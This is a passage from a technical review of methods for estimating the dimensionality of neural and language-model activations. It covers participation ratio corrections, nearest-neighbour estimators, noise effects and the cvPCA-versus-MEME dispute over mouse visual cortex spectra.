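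Suppose neurons encode a variable on a ring, such as an animal's heading, with bell-shaped tuning curves whose width σ is a fraction of the full circle. Capturing 95% of the variance in their activity takes about 0.44/σ directions, so a single angle spreads over about nine directions when σ is 0.05 and about 44 when it is 0.01. With narrow tuning, two headings a short way apart activate almost entirely different neurons, so the ring of activity keeps bending into new directions. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a milder case, with one variable spread over about six directions.

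The number of directions needed to capture the variance grows exponentially with the number of variables. For eight variables and broad tuning, De and Chaudhuri found that capturing 95% of the variance takes more than 600,000 directions. They proved that growth is exponential even without narrow tuning if each neuron's response is a product of separate factors, such as a response to a stimulus multiplied by the level of attention. An exception is when each neuron responds strongly to nearly every value of the variable.

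For such a population, PCA would correctly give thousands of dimensions and TwoNN would correctly give eight. These results assume noiseless firing rates and idealised tuning, but noise would only add directions.

Two correct answers can also differ because they describe different scales. *A scale-dependent measure of system dimensionality* (Recanatesi, Bradde and colleagues, 2020) introduces a version of the participation ratio (PR) with an adjustable radius. The method takes all the points within a distance r of a data point, computes the PR from the covariance of that group alone, and averages the result over many such data points to get PR(r).

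This measure connects the spectral methods to the distance methods. When r is small, each group evenly fills a nearly flat patch of the surface. Its variance is equal in all D directions of the patch and zero in the others, so the PR is D, the same as the correlation dimension. When r is large enough to include the whole cloud, PR(r) is the ordinary global PR, but the correlation dimension falls to zero because every pair is already within range and a larger radius adds no more pairs.

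A noisy spiral drawn on a plane shows why one dimension estimate may not be enough. At the smallest scale, noise spreads the points in both directions, so the dimension is 2. At intermediate scales, the points follow the line of the spiral, so the dimension is 1. At the scale of the whole drawing, the spiral covers the plane, so the dimension is 2 again.

Recanatesi and colleagues also applied PR(r) to recordings from mice, in groups of 100 neurons. In visual cortex, frontal cortex and the midbrain, the dimension was on average 1.63 times as high at the smallest scale as at the largest. In the visual thalamus, which relays signals from the eye, it was about the same at every scale. They conclude that in the first three areas, similar activity patterns differ from one another in more ways than dissimilar ones do. But random variation in spike counts could also make the dimension higher at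 small scales, because it matters most at short distances.

Small samples still limit PR(r). A group of 20 points spans at most 19 directions after centring, so its PR cannot exceed 19, whatever the true dimension.

### Tests with a known answer

To find out when estimators fail, researchers need data of known dimension. Altan, Solla and colleagues built synthetic recordings for this purpose in *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings* (2021). They drew d independent signals from firing rates in a monkey's motor cortex and mixed them at random into 96 channels, the number in their real recordings. This gives a flat d-dimensional cloud.

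They bent the cloud by scaling each channel to run from 0 to 1 and applying the function (e^(αx) − 1)/(e^α − 1), which keeps 0 and 1 fixed and moves every value between them towards 0. At α = 16, which they used for strongly curved data, a channel at half its maximum drops to about 0.03% of that maximum.

They compared six estimators: a 90% variance cutoff, the PR, parallel analysis, MLE, TwoNN and Fisher separability, which measures how easily a flat boundary separates one point from the rest. Most tests used d = 6, because their real recordings had a dimension of about six. On flat data without noise, all six estimators were accurate. On the curved data, the errors of the three linear methods reached more than 400% of the true value, an estimate above 30. MLE and TwoNN remained accurate, and Fisher separability gave slightly low estimates. Parallel analysis was the best of the linear methods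 and handled moderate bending, up to an α of about 8.

In a separate test, Altan and colleagues multiplied each channel by a random number between 1 and 10, because the variances of real neurons can differ tenfold. Most estimates fell, but MLE and TwoNN stayed accurate on both flat and curved data. This makes sense because stretching an axis changes the variance along it but not the number of coordinates needed to specify a point. The result may not extend to language models with outlier coordinates, which can exceed the others by far more than a factor of ten and so dominate the distances between points.

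The distance methods, MLE and TwoNN, had a different weakness, becoming less reliable as the true dimensionality increased. MLE's estimates began to be too low above six dimensions, and Altan and colleagues warn against trusting either method above ten. On curved data, the estimates levelled off at around 13. Parallel analysis worked up to about 20 dimensions on flat data, but above that no method was reliable on flat or curved data.

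The methods also needed different amounts of data. For six-dimensional flat data, parallel analysis needed about 20 channels, while MLE and TwoNN also needed about 600 samples. For curved data, MLE and TwoNN needed more than 50 channels, and TwoNN needed more than twice as many samples as MLE.

Noise caused every method to overestimate the dimension. Adding noise with only 1% of the signal's power made MLE and TwoNN overestimate the dimension of the curved data by about 200%, so a true value of six came out at about 18. Noise with 1% of the signal's power has 10% of its amplitude, which can easily be more than the distance between close neighbours.

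Altan and colleagues reduced this error by removing noise from the data first. For flat data, keeping only the leading principal components recovered the correct dimension. For curved data, they split the channels at random into two halves and trained a pair of neural networks to compress and rebuild each half, with a penalty if the two compressed versions differed. This process keeps signals that the halves share and discards independent noise. With this step, estimates were about 100% too high when noise was 20% of the signal's power, compared with about 200% too high at 1% noise without it.

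Fadanni and colleagues reran this benchmark with lFCI. Their results include the five true dimensions below:

| True dimension | Parallel analysis | MLE | TwoNN | lFCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Flat, 6 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Flat, 10 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Flat, 20 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 16.7 |
| Flat, 40 | 29.3 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 29.3 |
| Curved, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
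| Curved, 6 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Curved, 10 | 23.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Curved, 20 | 26.0 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 16.2 |
| Curved, 40 | 29.3 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 17.4 |

MLE gave a lower estimate for flat 40-dimensional data than for flat six-dimensional data. Researchers sometimes use estimates they know are biased to rank datasets or layers, but here the ranking is also wrong.

lFCI was closer than MLE and TwoNN in high dimensions, but it also fell short. Fadanni and colleagues explain its low values on the flat data by the very small variance in some of the 40 directions. When they gave all the directions equal variance, lFCI recovered the true dimension. Its reported range is a poor guide to its accuracy. For flat data with 20 dimensions the range was 16.45 to 17.06, which shows only that different patches agreed with one another.

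For the curved data, they blame uneven density instead of curvature. Most points lie in a dense core with a few far out in sparse regions, and δ stayed near 1 throughout, which they take as a sign that the data are not curved. But δ can miss curvature. In their table, parallel analysis found about 11 directions in the curved six-dimensional data. A flat six-dimensional cloud without noise can have at most six, so the surface must bend.

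### One network, four estimates

Both kinds of disagreement appear in a recurrent network of 256 units that Fadanni and colleagues trained. In one task, the network receives a stimulus in some direction and must respond immediately in the same direction. Its activity should depend on two variables, the response angle and the time since the start of the trial. The activity patterns form a rough cone, with time running along its axis and the angle going around it, so the expected dimension is 2.

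lFCI gave 2.35, MLE gave 3.34, parallel analysis gave 7 and TwoNN gave 7.03. The two highest values are almost the same but have different causes. Parallel analysis gave 7 because the cone tilts and bends through several flat directions, which is a reasonable answer about embedding dimension. TwoNN gave 7.03 because the network's units are noisy, and close neighbours differ mainly by noise. When Fadanni and colleagues thinned the data, which moves the nearest neighbours further apart, TwoNN fell to 2.05. Thinning would not change a true embedding dimension of seven. They suggest that uneven density probably explains the MLE value.

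The PR can be close to the right answer here even though it does not count the variables the network encodes. The first principal direction holds 64% of the variance, so the PR cannot exceed 1/0.64², or about 2.4, however many variables there are. Across the 20 tasks, the PR did not correlate with lFCI.

They trained ten networks on each task. On tasks where the network responds to a single stimulus, lFCI stayed between 2.2 and 2.6. TwoNN ranged from 5 to 12 before thinning and was about 2.5 afterwards. Parallel analysis ranged from 3 to 11 depending on the task and the training run. The consistency of lFCI supports it, but a biased method can also be consistent. Stronger evidence comes from a separate technique, locally linear embedding, which flattened the cone into a two-dimensional disc. Distance from the centre of the disc corresponded to time, and position around it corresponded to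 the response angle.

### Mouse visual cortex, where nobody knows the answer

Fadanni and colleagues reanalysed recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse as it viewed 2,800 natural images. The original study had found a very high linear dimension. De and Chaudhuri's result implies that activity with few intrinsic dimensions could also produce this if it lies on a strongly curved surface.

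Fadanni and colleagues reanalysed two recordings after removing directions unrelated to the images. A 95% variance cutoff gave about 1,200 dimensions, and the PR gave about 140. TwoNN gave about 55 for one recording and 30 for the other. lFCI peaked at 215 (range 115–245) and 189 (range 111–239). They put the dimension at about 150 and conclude that the surface is high-dimensional and flat, and that the TwoNN values are too low.

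Tests on data of known dimension give good reason to distrust TwoNN, which underestimates above about 20 dimensions, and severely above 100. But the agreement between lFCI and the PR is weaker support than it looks. When every point is scaled to length 1, the average squared cosine of the angle between two random points is 1/PR, if the PR is computed without centring again. FCI estimates dimension from the spread of the same angles, so the two will tend to agree on a roughly flat cloud.

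The evidence for flatness is even weaker. The 95th percentile of δ was 0.65 in both recordings, far below the threshold of 2, but points spread over a complete sphere can also fall below it. If 2,800 points lie on the surface of a sphere in 150 dimensions, the centre is one radius from every point and a typical point's nearest neighbour is about 1.2 radii away, so δ is only about 0.8. A low δ does count against a strongly curved surface of only a few dimensions, because neighbours on such a surface would be close together unless noise had pushed them apart. The recordings are therefore stronger evidence for a high intrinsic dimension than for flatness or any exact figure.

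### Finding the cause of a disagreement

A useful first check is to repeat the estimate at several scales, by thinning the data for TwoNN or increasing k for GRIDE. Facco and colleagues tried this on 50,000 points from a plane with slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points the estimate levelled off at 2, and with more points it rose because neighbours were close enough for the noise to matter. If the estimate stays steady over a range of scales, that suggests a real surface at those scales. If it keeps rising as points are added, the cause could be either noise or a high true dimension.

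Synthetic data can help separate these causes. A researcher can generate clouds of known dimension with as many points as the real data and run the estimator on them. If it returns about 20 for both 30- and 60-dimensional clouds, a result of 20 on real data is only a lower bound. Some estimators include this step. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) describes one that compares the observed neighbour distances with those in same-sized random samples from balls of each dimension, and picks the dimension that matches best. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) does something similar with GRIDE's ratio, to make the comparison less sensitive to short-range noise. Such calibration corrects for a small sample, but not for noise or uneven density that the simulated data lack.

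To show that a large linear count and a small intrinsic dimension are both correct, researchers need to find the surface the data lie on. Altan and colleagues suggest compressing the data with a nonlinear method to the estimated number of coordinates, then measuring how much of the variance those coordinates reproduce. If the coordinates reproduce most of it, the data have a low intrinsic dimension and the extra linear directions come from curvature. If not, the estimate may be too low, and Altan and colleagues advise reporting only the linear figure as an upper bound. That bound is safe only when the true dimension is below about 20, since parallel analysis gave 29 in the benchmark for data with 40 dimensions.

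## How many inputs and neurons does an estimate need?

A participation ratio (PR) computed from a sample is usually too low, even if the data are flat and free of noise. It can never exceed the number of inputs minus one, but it tends to be too low even when the true PR is well below that limit. Chun and colleagues calculated the size of this error.

They treat the sample matrix as a small piece of a vast one, with a row for every possible input and a column for every neuron. The researcher draws P rows and Q columns at random and sees only the entries where they cross. The true PR is the PR of the vast matrix. The naive PR comes from applying the usual formula to the piece, which is common practice. On average,

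1/(naive PR) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true PR)

The smallest of P, Q and the true PR has the most influence on the naive PR, because its reciprocal is the largest term in the sum. With 200 inputs, 100 neurons and a true PR of 50, the right-hand side is 0.035 and the naive PR is about 29. With the same sample and a true PR of 5,000, the naive PR is about 66, and it would stay below 67 however large the true PR was.

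If the researcher has every neuron, 1/Q drops out and the law gives a rule for sample size. The naive PR comes within 10% of the true value once P is at least nine times the true PR, and within 5% at nineteen times. A true PR of 50 therefore requires 450 inputs for 10% error and 950 for 5%. Researchers don't know the true PR in advance, but a naive PR close to P suggests that the sample is too small.

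The law assumes that P, Q and the true PR are all large, that the researcher draws rows and columns independently, and that all the rows have about the same length, as do all the columns. Chun and colleagues also give a version for uneven lengths. If s is the squared length of an input's activation vector, Pψ replaces P, where

ψ = (average of s)² / (average of s²)

Suppose that the activations for 10 of 100 prompts have ten times the squared length of the others. Then ψ is about 0.33, the 100 prompts count as only about 33, and a true PR of 50 gives a naive PR of about 20. The extreme activations common in language models can create this imbalance.

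### Pairing an input with itself

For centred activation vectors of equal length, 1/PR is the average squared cosine of the angle between two inputs' vectors. For two different inputs drawn at random, this average is 1/(true PR). But the naive formula averages over all P² ordered pairs, including the P pairs of an input with itself. These pairs have a squared cosine of 1 and make up 1/P of all pairs, so they add about 1/P to the average. Similarly, neurons add 1/Q because the PR also depends on the squared correlations between pairs of neurons, and every neuron correlates perfectly with itself.

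Chun and colleagues' correction leaves out these self-pairs. Before centring, the denominator of their corrected PR is

the average of Φ_iα Φ_jα Φ_iβ Φ_jβ over i ≠ j and α ≠ β

where Φ is the sample matrix, i and j are inputs, and α and β are neurons. Because the draws are independent, the expected value of this average equals its value in the vast matrix. They treat the numerator in the same way. Centring complicates the sums, because subtracting a mean brings other inputs into each product. The products then involve up to four inputs, all of which must differ, so the method needs at least four. A program can take the ordinary sums and subtract the terms with repeated indices, and its running time grows with the size of the matrix at the same rate as for the naive PR.

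Some bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is biased. This remaining bias grows in proportion to the true PR, while the naive PR's bias grows roughly with the square of the true PR. The correction also does not remove random scatter, so estimates from small samples still vary around the true value.

On artificial data with a true PR of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, with a slight error when there were very few inputs or neurons. Chun and colleagues also tested it on recordings from mouse, macaque and human visual areas. The true PR of these recordings is unknown, so they discarded inputs or neurons at random and checked whether the estimate changed. The corrected PR hardly changed, while the naive PR fell. A stable estimate can still describe the wrong population, for example if the electrodes sample some layers of cortex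 more than others. For such cases, they provide a version of the estimator that gives more weight to under-represented neurons or categories of input.

The correction also helps with the PR of small neighbourhoods. Chun and colleagues tested this on an artificial curved surface, shrinking the neighbourhoods until the smallest held only four points. The corrected local PR, which also used a second noisy copy of the data to cancel noise, approached the true dimension. The naive local PR was too low, and TwoNN was much too high.

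### Two classes of prompts

A researcher might want to know whether a language model represents harmful requests in fewer dimensions than harmless ones. Say the researcher records a layer with 4,096 units on 100 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, and both classes have a true PR of 50. According to the sampling law, the estimated PR would be about 33 for the harmful prompts and 47 for the harmless ones. The whole gap comes from the sample sizes, so it isn't evidence that the model compresses harmful requests.

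| Prompts | True PR | Naive PR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 47 |
| 100 | 100 | 49 |
| 90 | 100 | 47 |

Having too few prompts can also hide a real difference. If there were only 90 harmful prompts and their true PR were 100, their estimated PR would also be 47, and a twofold difference between the classes would not show up in the estimates.

These figures include the 1/Q term, which is only 0.0002 for 4,096 units. The term does not apply if the researcher has data from every unit and is asking only about this layer. Leaving it out changes the estimate for the harmless prompts from 47 to 48.

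A simple precaution is to draw 100 prompts at random from the larger class. Both classes then have an estimated PR of 33, which removes the false difference. But equal samples still shrink real differences. With 100 prompts per class, true PRs of 50 and 100 are estimated as 33 and 49. It is better to apply the correction for sampled inputs to both classes and use all the data.

Researchers often subsample their data and check by eye whether the PR levels off as the sample grows. A more precise check, based on the law, is to plot 1/(naive PR) against 1/P. If every unit is present, the points should fall on a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1/(true PR). For example, naive PRs of 33.3 from 100 prompts and 40 from 200 prompts extrapolate to a true PR of 50. Extrapolation becomes unreliable when the naive PR is close to P, because a small random error in the naive PR then produces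 a large error in the estimated true PR. With 100 prompts, a naive PR of 90 implies a true PR of 900, while 95 implies 1,900.

The naive PR is exact if the 100 harmful prompts are a complete benchmark and the question concerns only those prompts. It becomes an underestimate when the researcher uses it to describe harmful requests in general.

### Nine languages in Llama 3

Chun and colleagues tested their correction on Llama 3, using a translation dataset with the same 483 sentences in many languages. For each of nine languages, including English, Japanese, Turkish and Greek, they computed the PR from the activation vectors of the sentences' last tokens. They averaged the results across languages, then repeated the calculation on random subsets of the sentences, keeping all 4,096 units.

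Correcting only for the sampled sentences worked as well as the full correction, while correcting only for the sampled neurons did no better than the naive PR. Both results follow from the law, because the neuron term, 1/4,096, is negligible compared with the sentence term, 1/P.

They also measured every layer using a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language. The naive PR was far too low at every layer, but it still rose towards the middle of the model and then fell. The corrected profile showed finer detail that the naive one had lost. The law explains this too. When every layer has the same number of inputs, a higher true PR gives a higher naive PR, so the layers stay in the same order, but the differences between them shrink most where the PR is high. With 48 sentences, true PRs of 50 and 100 become about 24 and 32.

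A naive profile from one set of inputs is usually good enough to find the layer where the PR peaks, as long as the vectors' lengths are about equally uneven in each layer, but it estimates the peak's height poorly. Comparing two models or two classes of prompt is riskier because the number of inputs may differ. The test covers one model and short sentences, and the true values are unknown, so the evidence for the correction here is again that its estimates are stable.

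### Does the dimension keep growing with more neurons?

Neuroscientists have argued more about the effect of unrecorded neurons than about the effect of untested inputs. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2016) found that the measured dimensionality of activity in the sensory cortex of alert rats grew in proportion to the number of neurons recorded. The sampling law predicts roughly this for small groups of neurons, because 1/Q is then the largest term, so the question is whether the growth stops as more neurons are recorded.

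Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, imaged about a million neurons across the mouse cortex almost simultaneously and found that dimensionality kept rising as they included more neurons. Half the variance lay in sixteen dimensions related to the animal's behaviour. The rest was spread over dimensions with no obvious link to behaviour, each a fine-grained pattern across the whole cortex, and the number of these dimensions grew with the number of neurons. In Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, Alipasha Vaziri, whose laboratory made the recordings, suggests that earlier estimates were low because researchers could not record enough neurons.

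The quantity that kept growing was "reliable" dimensionality, not the PR. Manley, Lu and colleagues (2024) use that name in *scaling_analysis*, the code released with the final article. They estimated this dimensionality with shared variance component analysis (SVCA), which splits the neurons into two sets, looks for patterns of activity common to both, and checks whether both sets still share them at other times. SVCA counts every reliable pattern, even one that carries very little variance.

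The PR gives such patterns almost no weight. If sixteen directions hold half the variance, the squared shares sum to at least 0.5²/16, or 1/64, so the PR cannot exceed 64, even with a million other directions. A count of reliable directions can therefore grow without limit while the PR of the same data levels off.

There is good evidence that the PR does level off. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, use an exact formula for N neurons:

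PR = N / [1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)]

Here v measures how much the neurons' variances differ, m is the average covariance between two neurons, and s measures how much those covariances differ, each divided by the average variance. The formula is the sampling law for columns in another form, with 1 + v² allowing for neurons of unequal variance. As N grows, the PR approaches 1/(m² + s²), so even weak correlations impose a low limit. If s is 0.1 and m is close to zero, the PR can never exceed 100.

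Dahmen and colleagues recorded between 125 and 520 neurons per session in mouse visual cortex and used the formula to estimate that the PR levels off at a few thousand neurons. To test the extrapolation, they used imaging data from mouse frontal cortex to predict the PR of up to 10,000 neurons from random groups of 275. On average, the predictions agreed with the measured values to within one standard deviation. This strongly supports the formula at that scale, although the formula assumes that a small group of neurons has the same correlations as the larger population.

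The estimate also depends on where the sampled neurons are. In *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, Wang, Mai and colleagues derived the same kind of limit and found that the PR levelled off when they sampled neurons at random from the whole brain of larval zebrafish. But a microscope often records all the neurons in one region instead. If neighbouring neurons behave alike, widening that region adds new kinds of activity as well as more neurons, so the PR can seem to grow without limit.

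In their response to reviewers, Wang and colleagues note that the PCA-based estimate in the million-neuron study also levelled off, so the choice of measure explains some of the disagreement, though perhaps not all of it. *A detailed investigation of Shared Variance Component Analysis* reanalysed published recordings from mouse cortex using SVCA and found that reliable dimensionality also approached a limit. This result casts doubt on the claim of unbounded growth, which was itself based on SVCA.

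A researcher can record every unit in a layer of a language model, so this dispute has no direct equivalent there. The comparable question is how the estimate changes with the number of inputs. The number of directions that recur in new prompts should rise as the dataset grows, because more prompts make weaker directions detectable. The corrected PR should stay roughly constant as long as the new prompts come from the same source. If it keeps rising, the new prompts probably differ in kind from the old ones, much as a wider field of view brings in new kinds of neurons. Missing units matter only if the researcher studies a sample of the units and draws conclusions about all of them.

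### Low dimensions in brain waves

The correction fails if the rows are not independent, and neuroscientists had this problem long before they could record thousands of cells. In the 1980s, some of them looked for chaos, irregular behaviour produced by simple deterministic rules, in the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records brain activity from electrodes on the scalp. Soong and Stuart (1989), in *Evidence of chaotic dynamics underlying the human alpha-rhythm electroencephalogram*, argued for chaos in the alpha rhythm, an oscillation of about ten cycles per second.

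A single electrode records one number at a time, so researchers built each vector from several readings taken a fixed interval apart. If a few variables and deterministic rules generated the signal, these vectors would lie on a low-dimensional surface no matter how many readings each contained, whereas random noise would fill every dimension. The researchers estimated the correlation dimension from the number of pairs of vectors that were close together, and a low value looked like evidence of chaos.

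An electrode takes readings so quickly that each vector is almost the same as the one before. The vectors therefore trace a curve through the space, and many of the closest pairs are readings taken moments apart. Because a curve is one-dimensional, these pairs lower the estimate whatever the signal is.

James Theiler, a physicist, proposed ignoring all pairs of readings recorded less than a chosen time apart, a gap now known as the Theiler window. This removes few pairs, only about 2% of them with 10,000 readings and a window of 100. Hegger, Kantz and Schreiber (1998), in *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods*, advise choosing a generous window, because the usual measures of how long a signal stays correlated can be too short. For some signals the window would have to be about as long as the recording, and they then recommend giving up on the estimate.

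Researchers also began to compare the EEG with surrogate data, a null model for signals that unfold over time. A common method breaks the signal into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount without changing its strength, and adds the waves back together. The result has the same correlations over time as the original but is otherwise random. If the estimator returns the same low dimension for the surrogates, that value is not evidence of deterministic rules.

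In *Re-examination of the evidence for low-dimensional, nonlinear structure in the human electroencephalogram*, Theiler and Rapp (1996) applied both methods to recordings that had earlier seemed low-dimensional. They concluded that the low dimension came from correlations between successive readings, and that filtered random noise might describe the signals better. The correlation dimension was also poor at distinguishing a resting brain from one doing a mental task. Preliminary results from their collaboration covered 220 signals, with 39 surrogates for each. A signal that was filtered noise would have a one in 40 chance of a lower dimension than all 39 surrogates.

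The re-examination did not rule out that the EEG is more than filtered noise. Palus (1996) also used surrogates and found a component that linear filtering could not explain, but it was inconsistent with low-dimensional chaos. Schreiber (1999) notes more generally that correlations over time and chance fluctuations in small samples are both easy to mistake for deterministic structure.

Sample size also limits how high an estimate of the correlation dimension can be. As Schreiber notes, any finite set of points has a dimension of zero, so every estimate extrapolates from the distances that the data cover. *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems* (Eckmann and Ruelle, 1992) derives the limit. N points form about N²/2 pairs. In D dimensions, reducing the distance tenfold divides the number of pairs within that distance by 10^D. At least one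 pair must remain, so an estimate made over a tenfold range of distances cannot exceed about 2 log₁₀ N. This limit is 6 for a thousand points and 12 for a million. An estimate near the limit is not evidence that the data are low-dimensional, because noise would give the same result.

About 180 independent inputs are enough for the naive PR to come within 10% of a true value of 20, but measuring a correlation dimension of 20 over a tenfold range of distances would take about ten billion.

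### Tokens from the same text

In most language models, each token's activation vector depends on all the tokens before it, so vectors from the same text share information about its topic, language and style, even when the tokens are far apart. A researcher who takes 10,000 tokens from ten texts therefore has far fewer than 10,000 independent samples.

Leaving out self-pairs doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the true PR is 50, which means the squared cosine between tokens from different texts averages 0.02, and suppose it averages 0.25 between tokens from the same text. If 100 texts supply 100 tokens each, about 1% of the pairs come from the same text and the corrected PR is about 45. If ten texts supply 1,000 tokens each, about 10% of the pairs come from the same text and the corrected PR drops to about 23. Both samples have 10,000 rows. If those rows were independent, even the naive PR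 would be almost exactly 50.

The safest remedy is to take one token from each text, as Li and colleagues did when they tracked spectra through training. A researcher who wants to use more tokens can extend Chun and colleagues' rule by requiring the inputs in each product to come from different texts, not just to be different tokens. This works like a Theiler window as long as the whole text. It makes better use of the tokens, but an estimate from ten texts would still be erratic.

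Prompts written separately can also be dependent. Safety researchers often build a large test set by putting the same harmful requests into several standard wordings. Fifty requests in twenty wordings make 1,000 prompts, but any two that share a request or a wording are likely to have similar activations. If the harmless prompts in a comparison all came from different sources, the harmful set could appear to have fewer dimensions just because of how the researchers assembled it. Reporting the number of distinct requests and wordings along with the number of prompts would let readers spot this problem.

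Nearest-neighbour estimators carry the same risk here as with the EEG. If a token's nearest neighbours mostly come from its own text, the estimate describes variation within single texts rather than the surface that many texts form together. Excluding neighbours from the same text would show how much this matters. A researcher could also build surrogates by randomising each text's activations along the token sequence, using the same random shifts for every unit to preserve the correlations between units and between successive tokens. If TwoNN gave the same dimension for the real activations and the surrogates, those correlations would be enough to explain the result. This comparison cannot test the PR, because the surrogates have the same covariance as the data and therefore the same PR.

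## How does noise distort the estimate, and what plays the part of noise in a language model?

In neuroscience, noise is the variation in a response across repeats of the same stimulus, and signal is the average response over a very large number of repeats. An estimate of dimension from single responses reflects both. Noise can raise or lower the participation ratio (PR), depending on how many directions it occupies.

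Suppose the signal in 1,000 neurons has a variance of 10 along each of ten directions, so its PR is 10. Each neuron then adds its own independent noise with a variance of 0.1. The noise has the same total variance as the signal, 100, but covers all 1,000 directions thinly. The PR becomes

(100 + 100)² / (10 × 10.1² + 990 × 0.1²) ≈ 39

The total variance has doubled, which quadruples the numerator. The noise variances are small, so their squares add almost nothing to the denominator. With enough neurons, independent noise multiplies the PR by about (1 + noise/signal)², where noise and signal are total variances.

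Now suppose that all the noise lies along one new direction, as it would if a single fluctuation moved every neuron together. The PR is 200² / (10 × 10² + 100²), or about 3.6, well below the true value of 10. Real noise is usually a mixture. *Targeted dimensionality reduction enables reliable estimation of neural population coding accuracy* (Heller and David, 2022) cites several studies in which a few directions dominate the noise that neurons share, and names changes in arousal and attention as possible causes. Shared noise can also raise the PR. If it covered ten new directions evenly, the PR would be 20.

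Averaging over repeats reduces these errors but does not remove them. In *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling*, Kay, Prince and colleagues (2025) analysed functional MRI (fMRI) scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The scans were of eight people who viewed thousands of photographs, each up to three times. In a region that responds to faces, the effective dimensionality was 2 to 4 for the signal, 9 to 18 for the noise and 4 to 10 for the averaged responses. Averaging three repeats cuts the noise variance to a third, but the remaining noise variance was still nearly as large as the signal variance.

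### What a second repeat cancels

Multiplying two repeats removes noise that averaging leaves behind. Let a neuron's responses to the same image be s + n₁ and s + n₂, where s is the signal and n₁ and n₂ are the noise. Squaring one response gives s² plus a noise term that is always positive. Multiplying the two responses gives

(s + n₁)(s + n₂) = s² + s·n₁ + s·n₂ + n₁·n₂

and every term except s² averages to zero over many images if the noise has a mean of zero and is independent between repeats. For a neuron with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 2, single responses have a variance of 3 and averages of two responses have a variance of 2. The average product is 1, the correct signal variance.

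Cross-validated PCA (cvPCA) applies this idea to the whole eigenvalue spectrum. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. Find the principal directions of the first repeat.
2. Project both repeats onto each direction.
3. Multiply the two projections for each image, and average the products over images.

The result is the repeatable variance along each direction. This is near zero for a direction that contains only noise, whereas ordinary PCA would give a positive value.

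### Mouse visual cortex: one power law or two?

Stringer and colleagues introduced cvPCA in 2019 to study the visual cortex of mice. They showed each mouse about 2,800 photographs twice while recording about 10,000 neurons, and found that the repeatable variance along the nth principal component fell as 1/n. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) describes the experiment and reanalyses its seven recordings. Fadanni and colleagues later estimated the dimensionality of some of these recordings at about 150.

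They had a theory to explain this number. A flat spectrum would carry the most information because the neurons would use every direction equally. But if the eigenvalues fell more slowly than 1/n, very similar images would produce widely separated patterns of activity. A 1/n spectrum is the flattest that avoids this, so the mouse's visual cortex seemed to be as efficient as it could be while still responding similarly to similar images.

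Pospisil and Pillow showed that cvPCA gives a biased spectrum. The products remove noise from the variance along each direction, but the directions come from a single noisy repeat. Measuring a signal along the wrong perpendicular directions can only make its spectrum look flatter. For example, suppose that of two neurons, A and B, only A's signal varies, with a variance of 4. The correct spectrum is 4 and 0. If the neurons also share very strong noise that moves them up and down together, the first principal direction points along the diagonal between them. The signal variance is 2 along that diagonal and 2 at right angles to it, so cvPCA returns 2 and 2. The PR is then 2 instead of 1, and more images would not help.

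They checked this on simulated recordings that matched the real ones but had a known exponent, or rate of decay. cvPCA underestimated the exponent whether or not signal and noise lay along the same directions, but by less when they did. It also cannot return more eigenvalues than there are images, so 2,800 images give at most 2,800 eigenvalues, even from 10,000 neurons.

Their alternative, MEME, estimates the spectrum without looking for directions. It uses products of repeats from different images to estimate the sum of the eigenvalues, of their squares, of their cubes and so on, then searches for the spectrum whose sums best match these estimates. The researcher must choose the general shape of the spectrum in advance, but can check whether that shape fits.

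The mouse data fit a broken power law, not a single one, with an exponent of about 0.5 for roughly the first ten directions and about 1.2 after that. The table compares the two spectra. Its PRs are calculated for 10,000 neurons and use Pospisil and Pillow's finding that the PR was 1.68 times what a 1/n spectrum would predict.

| | 1/n spectrum | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the first direction relative to the tenth | 10 times | About 3 times |
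| Share of variance in the first ten directions | About 30% | About 30% |
| Directions needed for 75% of the variance | 902 | 357 |
| PR | About 58 | About 98 |

Correcting the spectrum raised the PR by two thirds and cut the 75% count by more than half. The PR rose because variance is spread more evenly across the first ten directions than in a 1/n spectrum, and the count fell because the later eigenvalues shrink faster. The preprint describes the dimensionality as higher by one measure and lower by the other. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), calls the representation "substantially lower-dimensional", which is true when dimensionality is measured by the 75% count.

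Pospisil and Pillow emphasise that about ten features dominate. These features are easier to read than single neurons, with a signal-to-noise ratio 7.7 times as high on average, because many neurons carry each feature and their independent noise partly cancels. The evidence against a 1/n spectrum is how the variance is divided among those ten features and how quickly it falls after them. Their 30% share of the variance is not evidence against it, because a 1/n spectrum would put the same share in its first ten directions.

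Kay and colleagues' simulations support the criticism of cvPCA. Simple averaging and cvPCA were the worst at recovering the true dimensionality and exponent, while MEME approached the true values fastest. The comparison favoured MEME somewhat because the simulated spectra were power laws, the kind of shape MEME was fitting. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also reports an exponent close to 1, in 166 neurons from macaque visual cortex, but it used cvPCA, so its result is open to the same criticism.

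### Human visual cortex

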